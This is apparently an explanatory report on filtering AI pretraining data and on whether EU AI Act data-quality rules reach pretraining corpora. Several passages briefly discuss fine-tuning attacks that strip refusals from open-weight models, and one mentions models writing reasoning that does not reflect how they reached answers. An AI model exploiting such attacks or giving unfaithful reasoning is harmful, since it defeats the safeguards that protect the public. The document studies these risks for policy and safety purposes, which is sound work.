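# Legal data quality requirements and the filtering of AI pretraining data for safety

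## Pretraining data, filters and data quality laws

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text. Most of this text comes from the public web. Before training, developers delete duplicates, spam and pages in the wrong language, and many also delete text they consider abusive, badly written or dangerous. A filter is the rule or program that selects the documents to delete. The text that remains is the pretraining corpus.

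Legislators have begun to regulate training data. Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be representative and as complete and free of errors as possible. Filtering can conflict with a requirement that data represent the people a system serves, because it changes who is represented in the data. For example, if a filter for abusive language mistakes one community's everyday speech for abuse, the corpus will contain less of that community's writing, and a hiring tool built on the resulting model may assess applications from its members less accurately. Without the filter, however, the model would train on real abuse, and some laws require or encourage the deletion of certain material.

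### From web crawl to corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that grows by regular snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI made an open language model. The institute started from 104 of these snapshots, reaching to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents before any filtering. A snapshot stores each web page as code, so software first extracts the main text by stripping out menus, headers and advertisements.

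Next, a small classifier predicts each document's language. A common choice is fastText, a simple and very fast program that returns a confidence score with each prediction. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, keeps a document if that score exceeds 0.5. *CORTEX* (2026) uses three passes: a quick check during extraction, then fastText, then a quality score that also penalises text in other languages. *CORTEX* reports that fastText has a recall of 1.000 for English on a standard benchmark, meaning it recognised practically every English sample. But the benchmark consists of Wikipedia paragraphs, so the result is weak evidence about forum posts or song lyrics, and the filter can still discard some people's English.

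The next step removes duplicates, which greatly reduces the number of documents. The same page often appears in multiple crawls, and boilerplate repeats across sites. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one copy per fingerprint. Fuzzy deduplication also catches near-copies. In *CuraWeb*, exact deduplication alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

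Developers disagree about how widely to deduplicate pretraining data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-copies only within each snapshot, because the team had noticed that pages recurring across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes deduplicating most of its data globally. It acknowledges the objection that this discards many good documents, but argues that the loss matters less with enough web data.

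Filtering in the narrow sense comes next, although teams vary the order. The Olmo team, for example, ran a first round of rule-based filters before it checked the language. Some filters remove every page on a listed website, whatever the page contains. *CuraWeb* used a list of spam and adult addresses to remove another 2.3 billion documents, which left 39.1 billion, about a fifth of the original collection.

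In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much web text, code, scientific writing and so on the model will see, and may repeat some documents to give them more weight. The Olmo team designed its deduplication so that it could later repeat the documents with the best quality scores. A low-scoring document can therefore pass every filter and still have less influence because others appear several times. Removal rates, the share of a group's documents that a filter deletes, don't measure this effect.

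### What filters look for

Developers filter out three kinds of text. Toxicity filters target hateful, abusive or sexually explicit material. Quality filters target text that is garbled, insubstantial or badly written. Hazardous-knowledge filters, the newest of the three, target technical information that could help someone cause mass harm. The techniques overlap. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the methods for removing harmful content into eight categories.

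The crudest method is the blocklist. Google researchers used one for C4, a widely copied web corpus that they built for their T5 model. The list contains obscene and sexual words and is named after the image company Shutterstock. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a single listed word is enough to mark a sentence as toxic. A string lookup takes almost no compute, which matters across billions of documents, and anyone can inspect the list. But the lookup ignores context, so it can't distinguish between a rape survivor's testimony, a page of sexual health advice and a pornographic story, which share much of their vocabulary.

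Instead of using a list, a toxicity classifier learns to predict whether people would label a text hateful or harmless, based on comments they have already labelled. The builders of Dolma, the open corpus behind earlier Olmo models, trained fastText models on hate-speech data in this way. The classifier weighs words together, so "kill" in a recipe for killing yeast need not count against the page. It also inherits the labellers' opinions, including their mistakes about speech unlike their own. Dolma's builders assessed their classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier single out as a notable exception in the literature.

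Most quality filters, by contrast, look for text that resembles examples of good text and discard the rest. OpenAI set the pattern with GPT-3 in 2020. It took documents from Wikipedia, book collections and a set of web pages popular on the forum site Reddit, trained a classifier to recognise text like them, and deleted web documents that were too dissimilar. An open copy of the Reddit set, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so those users' tastes helped define what counted as good text.

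Newer pipelines use language models to assess documents. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), fine-tuned models score every document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammatical correctness, depth, web noise and safety, and also check whether it jumps between topics. This scheme treats grammar and safety as parts of the same quality assessment. *Decouple Searching from Training* adds a test in which a small language model measures how predictable each document is, and treats extreme results as a sign of poor text.

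How much text a filter removes depends heavily on the method. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted what each removed from text that mentions identifiable people. The Shutterstock list removed a few percent, and three toxicity classifiers removed less than one percent. A filter that kept only text resembling OpenWebText removed a third or more. But the fastText classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training*, also a quality filter, removes only about 3 percent of the English corpus. Still, quality filters are probably the first thing to check for anyone worried about whose writing is removed, even though people argue more about toxicity filters.

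Hazardous-knowledge filters combine keyword searches with trained classifiers. The biology filter built for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, sends documents containing suspicious keywords to a classifier.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most of these classifiers end in the same decision. The classifier gives each document x a score s(x), here a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold t, and the rule is:

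delete x if s(x) ≥ t

A quality filter fits the same rule if s(x) measures how far the document is from the reference text. A blocklist is the crudest case, where s(x) is 1 for any match and 0 otherwise.

No classifier separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, so a filter can delete harmless documents (false positives) or keep harmful ones (false negatives). In a hypothetical example, one classifier screens 1,000 documents, 50 harmful and 950 harmless, at three different thresholds.

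| Threshold t | Harmful documents deleted | Harmful documents kept (false negatives) | Harmless documents deleted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 240 |

Lowering the threshold t from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 20 more harmful documents and 55 more harmless ones, which is fewer than three harmless documents for each harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.2 removes only 8 more harmful documents and another 180 harmless ones, which is more than twenty for each. At 0.2, five out of six deleted documents are harmless. Because harmless text is much more common than harmful text, even a modest error rate on it deletes many harmless documents.

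The right threshold t depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let a be the loss from deleting a harmless document and b the loss from keeping a harmful one. If s(x) were a true probability that x is harmful, the expected loss would be s(x) · b from keeping x and (1 − s(x)) · a from deleting it. Deletion has the smaller expected loss when s(x) is above a / (a + b), and the two are equal at that point, so that fraction is the right threshold. A developer who thinks keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as deleting a harmless one should set t at 0.1.

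Real scores may not be probabilities of this kind. In the invented table, 75 documents score between 0.5 and 0.9, but only 20 of them are harmful. When scores aren't probabilities, the developer has to try thresholds on labelled examples and count the errors, as the table does. The developer must also decide how much weight to give each kind of error, which is a value judgement that no classifier can supply. O'Brien and colleagues openly preferred deleting too much biology text to letting dangerous material through. When filtering for quality, the Laguna team leaned the other way and deliberately kept some middling and poor documents, partly to preserve rare kinds of content.

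The table also doesn't show whose writing the errors affect. Suppose 100 of the 950 harmless documents are in a minority dialect, and at t = 0.5 they account for 30 of the 60 false positives. The filter then deletes 30 percent of the harmless dialect documents and 3.5 percent of the other harmless ones. A developer who looks only at the total sees 60 errors among 950 harmless documents and could consider that acceptable.

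### Why developers filter before training

Deleting text seems an indirect way to make a chatbot safer, since developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining. This later stage, called post-training, is easier to revise. If the model refuses too much, the developer can correct that in the next version, whereas the model can learn from text deleted before pretraining only if someone includes it in further training.

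Post-training tends to change what a model does with its knowledge without removing the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues review attempts to make refusals hard to remove, and report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently defeat these attempts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which the developer cannot recall once copies are in circulation. A model that never saw the dangerous text has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it from scratch. The argument for filtering is weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can also monitor requests and answers and block the harmful ones.

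Other reasons for filtering have little to do with refusals. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to hold at all, however well the model behaves. Personal information is a similar concern, since a model may repeat what it has memorised. Junk documents also use computing time that could be spent on better ones.

Developers can also use toxicity scores for purposes other than deletion. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected toxic content in the data for its Llama 3 models without removing it, and used the information at a later stage of development.

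### What leading developers disclose

The open projects described above publish counts at each step, but the companies with the most capable models publish much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that openness had declined. The makers of C4 released both a filtered and an unfiltered version, while most recent reports offer a generic sentence or two. They found no mention of any strategy for filtering out harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude.

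Documents from 2026 continue the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" in its account of training data, but does not specify there what the classifiers look for. When version 5.2 followed in November, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* no meaningful change in the training section.

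OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes filtering for quality, a process to reduce personal information, and safety classifiers that limit harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers the subject in one sentence, which mentions only a data processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information. The brevity is odd, because OpenAI lists the composition of its pretraining data among the things it improved to make Astra better aligned.

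The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds, for instance, that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and that the sources include Common Crawl. It describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It lists measures against illegal content that "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known illegal ones. It gives no thresholds, error rates or removal rates, overall or for any group.

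Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, reports filtering out pornographic and violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse, "on a case-by-case basis". The card does not explain how Google decides each case. Google's public summary for Gemma 4, a family of open models, received a C from AIAL, a research lab in Dublin that grades these summaries. The lab deducted points mainly where Google gave general information but the official template calls for detail.

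Commercial secrecy probably explains much of this. As a result, a company that wants to build a hiring tool on one of these models cannot find out from such documents how much of any group's writing the filters removed. Overall figures are evidently not hard to produce, since *CuraWeb* and *Olmo 3* both contain some. Figures by group would take more work, because someone would first have to identify which documents belong to which group.

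### Two meanings of "quality"

Lawyers and engineers mean different things by data quality. In law, it means fitness for a purpose. Under the AI Act, data quality depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider designs it, so the same data can be good enough for one system and inadequate for another. In the engineering of pretraining data, quality often means resemblance to a reference text such as Wikipedia, or a high score from a model trained to apply a similar standard. Developers then judge a filter by whether the model trained on the filtered text does better on benchmarks.

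Quality filters and legal data quality requirements often agree, for example on garbled text, spam and pages of repeated menus, which serve no purpose and don't resemble an encyclopedia. They differ on text that is informal, non-standard or unpleasant but true to how people write. A quality filter may reject a page of workers' complaints about their shifts, full of slang and spelling mistakes, even though a provider building a tool to sort such complaints would want that page. The meaning of "free of errors" differs too. A spelling mistake counts as an error for a classifier that rewards correct grammar, but it is accurate data in a collection meant to show how applicants really write.

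The Laguna team's decision to keep weaker documents shows that engineers know resemblance is not the only thing that matters. But their concern is the model's performance and the range of topics and styles in the data, rather than whether the data covers the people a particular system will affect. Developers also assemble a pretraining corpus before anyone knows whether the model will screen job applicants, tutor children or write code, so they cannot yet test whether the data is fit for that purpose.

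## What the EU AI Act requires of training data, and whether pretraining is covered

Article 10 of the AI Act ties data quality to a system's intended purpose. A pretraining corpus doesn't have one yet, so it is unclear whether Article 10 covers pretraining data. If it does, somebody has a legal duty to find out what a pretraining filter removed. Otherwise, the duty begins later, with the data that the maker of a particular product adds or tests on.

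The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus barely changed what Article 10 requires. It moved the paragraph on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a and gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply. A provider is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

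### Managing the data

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions. Training data is "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Developers use validation data to tune the training process and notice when a model has merely memorised its examples. Testing data provides an independent check of the system before it goes on the market.

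The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the provider to manage all of this data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that the provider's practices must cover. One is data preparation, which expressly includes cleaning. Filtering is a form of cleaning, so those practices must cover any filter the provider runs. The provider must also formulate its assumptions about what the data represents, for example that web essays resemble those pupils write in class.

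Two further duties matter most for filtering. The provider must look for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

Suppose a company trains a tool to mark school essays, a use in one of the areas the Act treats as high-risk. Before training, it runs a filter that deletes essays containing abusive language. Pupils who write about racism or violence at home often quote it, so the filter deletes many of their essays. Paragraph 2 does not forbid the filter, but the company has to examine the filter's effects and then either change it or find other essays to replace the deleted ones.

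Paragraph 2 regulates how the provider handles data. A careful provider could comply with it and still end up with poor data, so paragraph 3 sets criteria for the data itself.

### What the qualifiers do

Paragraph 3 sets four criteria, which again depend on the intended purpose. Data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and contain no errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary at the top of the same page omits the qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", which makes the requirement sound stricter than it is. The Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force.

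Article 10 requires data sets to be "sufficiently" representative, so a data set can fall somewhat short for some group and still pass. Because the article gives no numerical threshold, a provider has to argue that its own data is representative enough.

"To the best extent possible" most naturally applies to errors and completeness only. If so, a provider's effort counts when judging errors and completeness, but the data must be representative enough however hard the provider tried. Article 10 doesn't specify whether "possible" takes account of cost, which matters for web text because no company can check billions of documents by hand. The qualifier still places some limit on careless filtering. In the invented table in the previous section, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removed 8 more harmful documents and another 180 harmless ones. A provider that chose 0.2 would struggle to describe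 the result as complete to the best extent possible, unless those 8 documents were very dangerous.

Errors include wrong labels, because *Recital 67* applies the criteria to data sets "including the labels". (Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that help with interpretation but create no duties.) An essay labelled with the wrong grade therefore counts as an error, but a hateful web page probably doesn't if the page exists and the corpus records it correctly. People who label comments to train a toxicity filter can also make mistakes, but their labels are used to fit the filter's parameters rather than the system's, so the definition of training data doesn't obviously cover them.

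The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" makes the completeness requirement possible to meet. No collection of text is complete in general, but a collection of essays can contain everything needed by a tool that marks 16-year-olds' work. The phrase also gives providers some control over the standard they must meet, because they specify the purpose themselves and a narrower purpose needs less data. That control is limited because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales material and technical documentation as well as the instructions for use, so a company can't describe a narrow purpose in the manual and a broad one in its advertisements.

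Under the last sentence of paragraph 3, which is important for pretraining, a provider may meet the criteria with a single data set or with several in combination. For example, the marking company could combine essays from city schools with essays from rural ones, even though neither set would meet the criteria alone.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Article 3 of the Act defines more than sixty terms, but not "representative", which has at least three possible meanings when applied to data. Data can mirror a population, so that each group has the same share of the data as of the population. It can include enough examples of each group, whatever the group's share of the population. Or it can match the people, places and conditions involved in the system's use.

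These can pull apart. Suppose 4 percent of a country's pupils write in a regional dialect, and the marking company tests its tool on 5,000 essays. A test set that mirrors the country contains 200 dialect essays. If the tool gets 10 percent of such essays wrong, a test on n of them measures that error rate with a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

The margin is about 4.2 percentage points for the 200 essays and, at the same error rate, about 0.8 points for the other 4,800, so the company could miss a real difference between the groups. It would need about 865 dialect essays to reduce their margin to 2 points, more than four times as many as their share of the population would give. That set would cover the dialect adequately but would no longer match the national population. The national share is irrelevant, however, if the company sells the tool only in a region where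 a third of pupils write the dialect.

In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the legal scholar van Bekkum (2024) gives an example of data that describes the wrong people. A government body wants to know whether its system for detecting fraud in student grants disadvantages some ethnic groups. Public statistics on ethnicity by postal code exist, but they describe the general population rather than grant recipients, so they are probably not representative for this test.

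The wording of Article 10 fits a requirement for adequate coverage and suitability to the setting of use better than a requirement for data to mirror the affected population. Data must have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. The word "sufficiently" also suggests a minimum more than a need to match percentages. Still, a provider whose data mirrors the affected population would have a respectable argument that it complies.

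How much a filter matters depends on which meaning is chosen. The previous section described a filter that deletes 30 percent of harmless dialect documents and 3.5 percent of the others. Applied to the mirroring set above, it would leave 140 dialect essays out of 4,772, cutting their share from 4 percent to 2.9 percent, so the set would no longer mirror the population. In a web corpus of billions of documents, however, the remaining 70 percent of dialect text might be far more than adequate coverage requires. Even then, the removal rate alone can't establish that coverage is adequate, because filters don't delete at random. If the filter deletes the documents with the most distinctive dialect, the corpus may contain plenty of mild dialect but very little distinctive dialect.

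### Article 4a: using sensitive data to find bias

A provider can't check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to them. In van Bekkum's example, the fraud system uses a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of these reveals ethnicity by itself, but any could be a proxy for it. The government body needs data on the students' ethnicity to find out.

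The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits the use of such data in principle. Its special categories include data on ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, and EU law also prohibits discrimination on these grounds. An organisation can ask people for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that valid consent is often unobtainable and that, as far as he knows, no national law in Europe allows the data to be used without it for this purpose.

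The original Article 10(5) made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a(1) now contains it. A provider may use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. The conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data, pseudonymises it and protects it with state-of-the-art security.
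- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 10(1) lists Article 4a(1) among its quality criteria, although Article 4a(1) grants a permission. The sensible interpretation is that a provider who uses the permission must meet its conditions.

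Article 4a(2) makes the larger change by extending the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explain that harmful bias can arise in these other systems and models too, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

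The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore now use data on ethnicity to find out whose writing its pretraining filter deletes, if it meets the conditions. Article 4a doesn't require it to do so. The developer couldn't give the underlying personal data to a customer who wanted to check the result, but it could presumably share an overall removal rate that identifies nobody.

### When the rules apply

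According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 10. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two new dates on its page explaining the regime, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

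Legislators said they delayed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The permission in Article 4a applies earlier than those duties, so that providers can start looking for bias before they have to.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU has only gained time. That is about right for Article 10, because its criteria have not changed and their scope is still in doubt.

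Some systems may avoid the duties for longer. A European Commission Q&A published before the Omnibus says that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only once they are significantly modified, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. If the same principle applies to the new dates, a marking tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 10 until its maker significantly modifies it.

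### Does Article 10 reach pretraining?

Article 10 fairly clearly binds the provider of a high-risk system, though which data it covers is a separate question. A company that only sells a general-purpose model has its own duties under Chapter V, which are largely documentation and disclosure. According to the Commission's answers, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likewise assigns the general-purpose rules to the model's developer and the high-risk rules to the firm that builds the model into, say, a recruitment product.

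On the narrow reading, this division also means that Article 10 covers only the data that the system's provider uses itself. The best argument for this reading is that data must be assessed against the system's intended purpose, and nobody can apply that test to a corpus meant for thousands of uses. The Act's structure also supports this reading. Legislators wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and it would be strange if the high-risk chapter indirectly imposed a second, stricter standard on the same corpora.

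Article 2(8) of the Act is a weaker argument for the narrow reading. It exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, but nearly all training happens before then. If the exemption covered training data, Article 10 would have almost nothing left to regulate.

Under paragraph 6, only the testing data has to meet the criteria when a system's development doesn't use "techniques involving the training of AI models". This makes sense for software that follows rules written by experts. On the narrow reading, however, a company that rents a language model and only writes instructions for it could also rely on paragraph 6, because it doesn't train anything. No training data would then fall under Article 10, even though the product depends on a model trained on trillions of words.

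The broad reading starts from paragraph 1, which requires high-risk systems to be "developed on the basis of" data sets that meet the criteria. The Act defines training data as data used to fit the learnable parameters. Pretraining sets nearly all the parameters of a language model, and the model then becomes part of the system. Taken literally, the corpus is therefore training data, and the provider of the system is responsible for it even if another company collected it. A supporter of the narrow reading can reply that the definition refers to training an AI *system*, which a model alone is not, but paragraph 1 itself refers to training AI *models*.

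The aim of the data rules also favours the broad reading. Recital 67 links good data to preventing illegal discrimination by AI systems, and a gap in a pretraining corpus can contribute to such discrimination. The narrow reading would also treat similar companies very differently. A firm that trained a small essay-marking tool from scratch would have to apply the data rules to every essay it used, while a competitor that rented a large model for the same job would have to apply them only to its test data.

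The weakness of the broad reading is that few companies could comply. A firm of twenty people can't inspect a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even if the model's developer allowed it to. Only companies that build high-risk systems on their own models are in a good position to comply, because they have access to the training data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that these companies have both sets of duties. A strict version of the broad reading could therefore drive smaller firms out of high-risk uses and leave those uses to the largest AI developers.

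The fine-tuning reading is a middle position based on the Act's sentence about combinations of data sets. It allows gaps in pretraining data as long as the fine-tuning data fills them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. This data is clearly training data, and the provider chooses it for a purpose. If a filter removed most of a dialect from the pretraining corpus, the marking company could add several thousand dialect essays of its own when fine-tuning.

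Whether this works depends on what "representative" means. Fifty million tokens of fine-tuning data would make up less than 0.0005 percent of a combined set with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which is too little to make the whole set mirror a population. It could still provide adequate coverage, particularly since fine-tuning data usually influences a model's behaviour much more per token than pretraining data does. The company must also know what is missing, but because it has never seen the pretraining corpus, it can only test the model on dialect essays and look for a drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning may also bring extra duties, because a company that changes a model enough can become the provider of a new one. Teichmann describes the threshold for this as one of the Act's grey areas.

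| Reading | Data that must meet the criteria | Effect on a company that rents a model and doesn't train it further |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Data that the system's provider uses itself | Arguably only its testing data |
| Broad | The pretraining corpus as well | It needs evidence about the corpus from the model's developer |
| Fine-tuning | Pretraining and later data in combination | It has no later training data with which to fill gaps |

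The Act's wording better supports the broad reading, but its structure better supports the narrow one. Authorities will probably adopt something close to the fine-tuning reading, if only because providers can comply with it. They would have to test for gaps left by pretraining and fix those they find, but not vouch for all the web data used in pretraining. This reading would be of little help in the common case where a company rents a model and does no further training.

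### What a downstream provider can ask for

A downstream provider builds a system on a model, usually someone else's. Punzi and colleagues studied the downstream provider's position with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, using a recruitment system that relies on another company's model without fine-tuning it. They write that the downstream provider has the final responsibility for complying with the high-risk rules, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence it needs. Their list of questions for such a provider covers every high-risk requirement, including Article 10. That approach makes most sense if at least some of the requirements apply to the underlying model.

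Article 25 of the Act addresses this problem. Paragraph 4, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces with the Omnibus changes, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The duty expressly covers suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

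The most detailed study of this duty is Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Schnurr argues that a supplier must hand over only what the provider needs for a specific legal obligation, and may decline broader requests. Apple and Microsoft, which are among CERRE's members, supported the series that includes the paper, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

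This makes the argument about pretraining circular, because the right to ask about the data under Article 10 depends on whether Article 10 covers it. Suppose the marking company asks a model's developer what share of dialect text its filter deleted. If Article 10 covers pretraining data, the company needs the figure to comply, and the developer must help. Otherwise, the developer can reply that the figure isn't necessary for any obligation under Article 10. Other high-risk requirements, such as the one on accuracy, might still justify the request. Schnurr suggests that providers should be able to ask for more information the more an input shapes their system's risks, and a language model that does the marking would shape them a great deal.

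Even a developer that has to help can object that the details are trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects secrets in some situations but doesn't mention the agreements in Article 25(4). Schnurr relies on a recital to extend the protection to those agreements. He suggests that the most sensitive information, such as where data came from, could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) itself doesn't currently provide a basis for either arrangement.

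Many downstream providers also have no contract with the model's developer, because they rent the model through a cloud company or buy a product that contains it. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts and limiting the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers who deal directly with the provider of the high-risk system. This would be easier to administer than dozens of separate agreements, but the company that ran the filter would be one or more steps away from the company that needs to know about it. Schnurr also acknowledges that Article 25 largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

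Article 25 also makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it turns an existing system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, to a high-risk use. The original provider must cooperate, and since the Omnibus this expressly includes informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". Because this duty covers only known problems, a developer might have to disclose a bad result if it measured how its filter treats different dialects, but would have nothing to disclose if it had never measured this.

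The original provider doesn't have to help those who turn its system into a high-risk one if it has clearly specified that nobody is to do so. A clear exclusion of high-risk uses could also keep a chatbot's developer outside Article 10. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider hasn't expressly and consistently excluded them.

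### What the authorities have decided

No authority can enforce Article 10 against a provider before December 2027, so there are no enforcement decisions yet. The Commission has not published guidance on the article either. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, lists the guidelines the Commission had published by late July 2026. They cover prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models, the classification of high-risk systems and transparency, but not the data requirements. The newest guidance reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, is a draft template for users of some high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

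In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which could state whether those requirements cover pretraining data. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as the draft acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Technical standards could help sooner, since a provider that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

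### A comparison with medical devices

Regulators outside the EU have also asked for representative data, though often in recommendations. One of the ten guiding principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), issued by the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts, is that training and test data should sufficiently represent the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, in a sample of adequate size. The principles are not binding, but on this point they are clearer than Article 10, because "adequate size" plainly refers to coverage and not just to matching percentages. They are also easier to apply, because the maker of a device that reads chest scans knows which patients it is for and can count how many of each group are in the data. The developer of a general-purpose model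 has no defined set of people to count.

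## Laws that require or encourage developers to remove data

While Article 10 gives providers reasons to keep data or collect more, other rules give developers reasons to delete it. Some of these rules require deletion, but more often the law requires a safe product and treats filtering as one way to achieve it, so the developer decides how much to remove.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

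The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk". Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its harm must be able to spread widely, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. An article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, quotes some of the Commission's examples, including a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

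Providers must assess and mitigate these risks, but the Act leaves the method to them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more specific. Following the code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the Code promise to use appropriate safety mitigations that can withstand deliberate attack. The first of the Code's eight examples is filtering and cleaning training data, such as data that could give a model bad habits like writing out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. This example doesn't mention dangerous knowledge, though filtering out dangerous biology data would clearly fit the description. The other examples include training the model to refuse certain requests,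 monitoring its inputs and outputs, and restricting who can use it.

The Code permits filtering without requiring it, but its risk assessment procedure can give developers a reason to filter. A signatory defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what the model can do, and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It adds a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the signatory must take further measures and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

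The reward is greatest for open-weight models, because further training can easily undo their refusals. The Code expressly mentions such fine-tuning attacks and requires signatories to consider how they will release the model. If an open-weight model could guide a novice through part of making a pathogen, removing the relevant biology from the pretraining data is one of the few mitigations that could make much difference.

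Signatories must also describe their safety mitigations, and the limitations of those mitigations, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code's example of a limitation is a side effect of training on examples of bad behaviour, which can make such behaviour harder to identify later. Deleting many harmless documents is a side effect of filtering, so signatories should arguably report that too. But the Code doesn't require removal rates by group, and the report doesn't go to the companies that build on the model.

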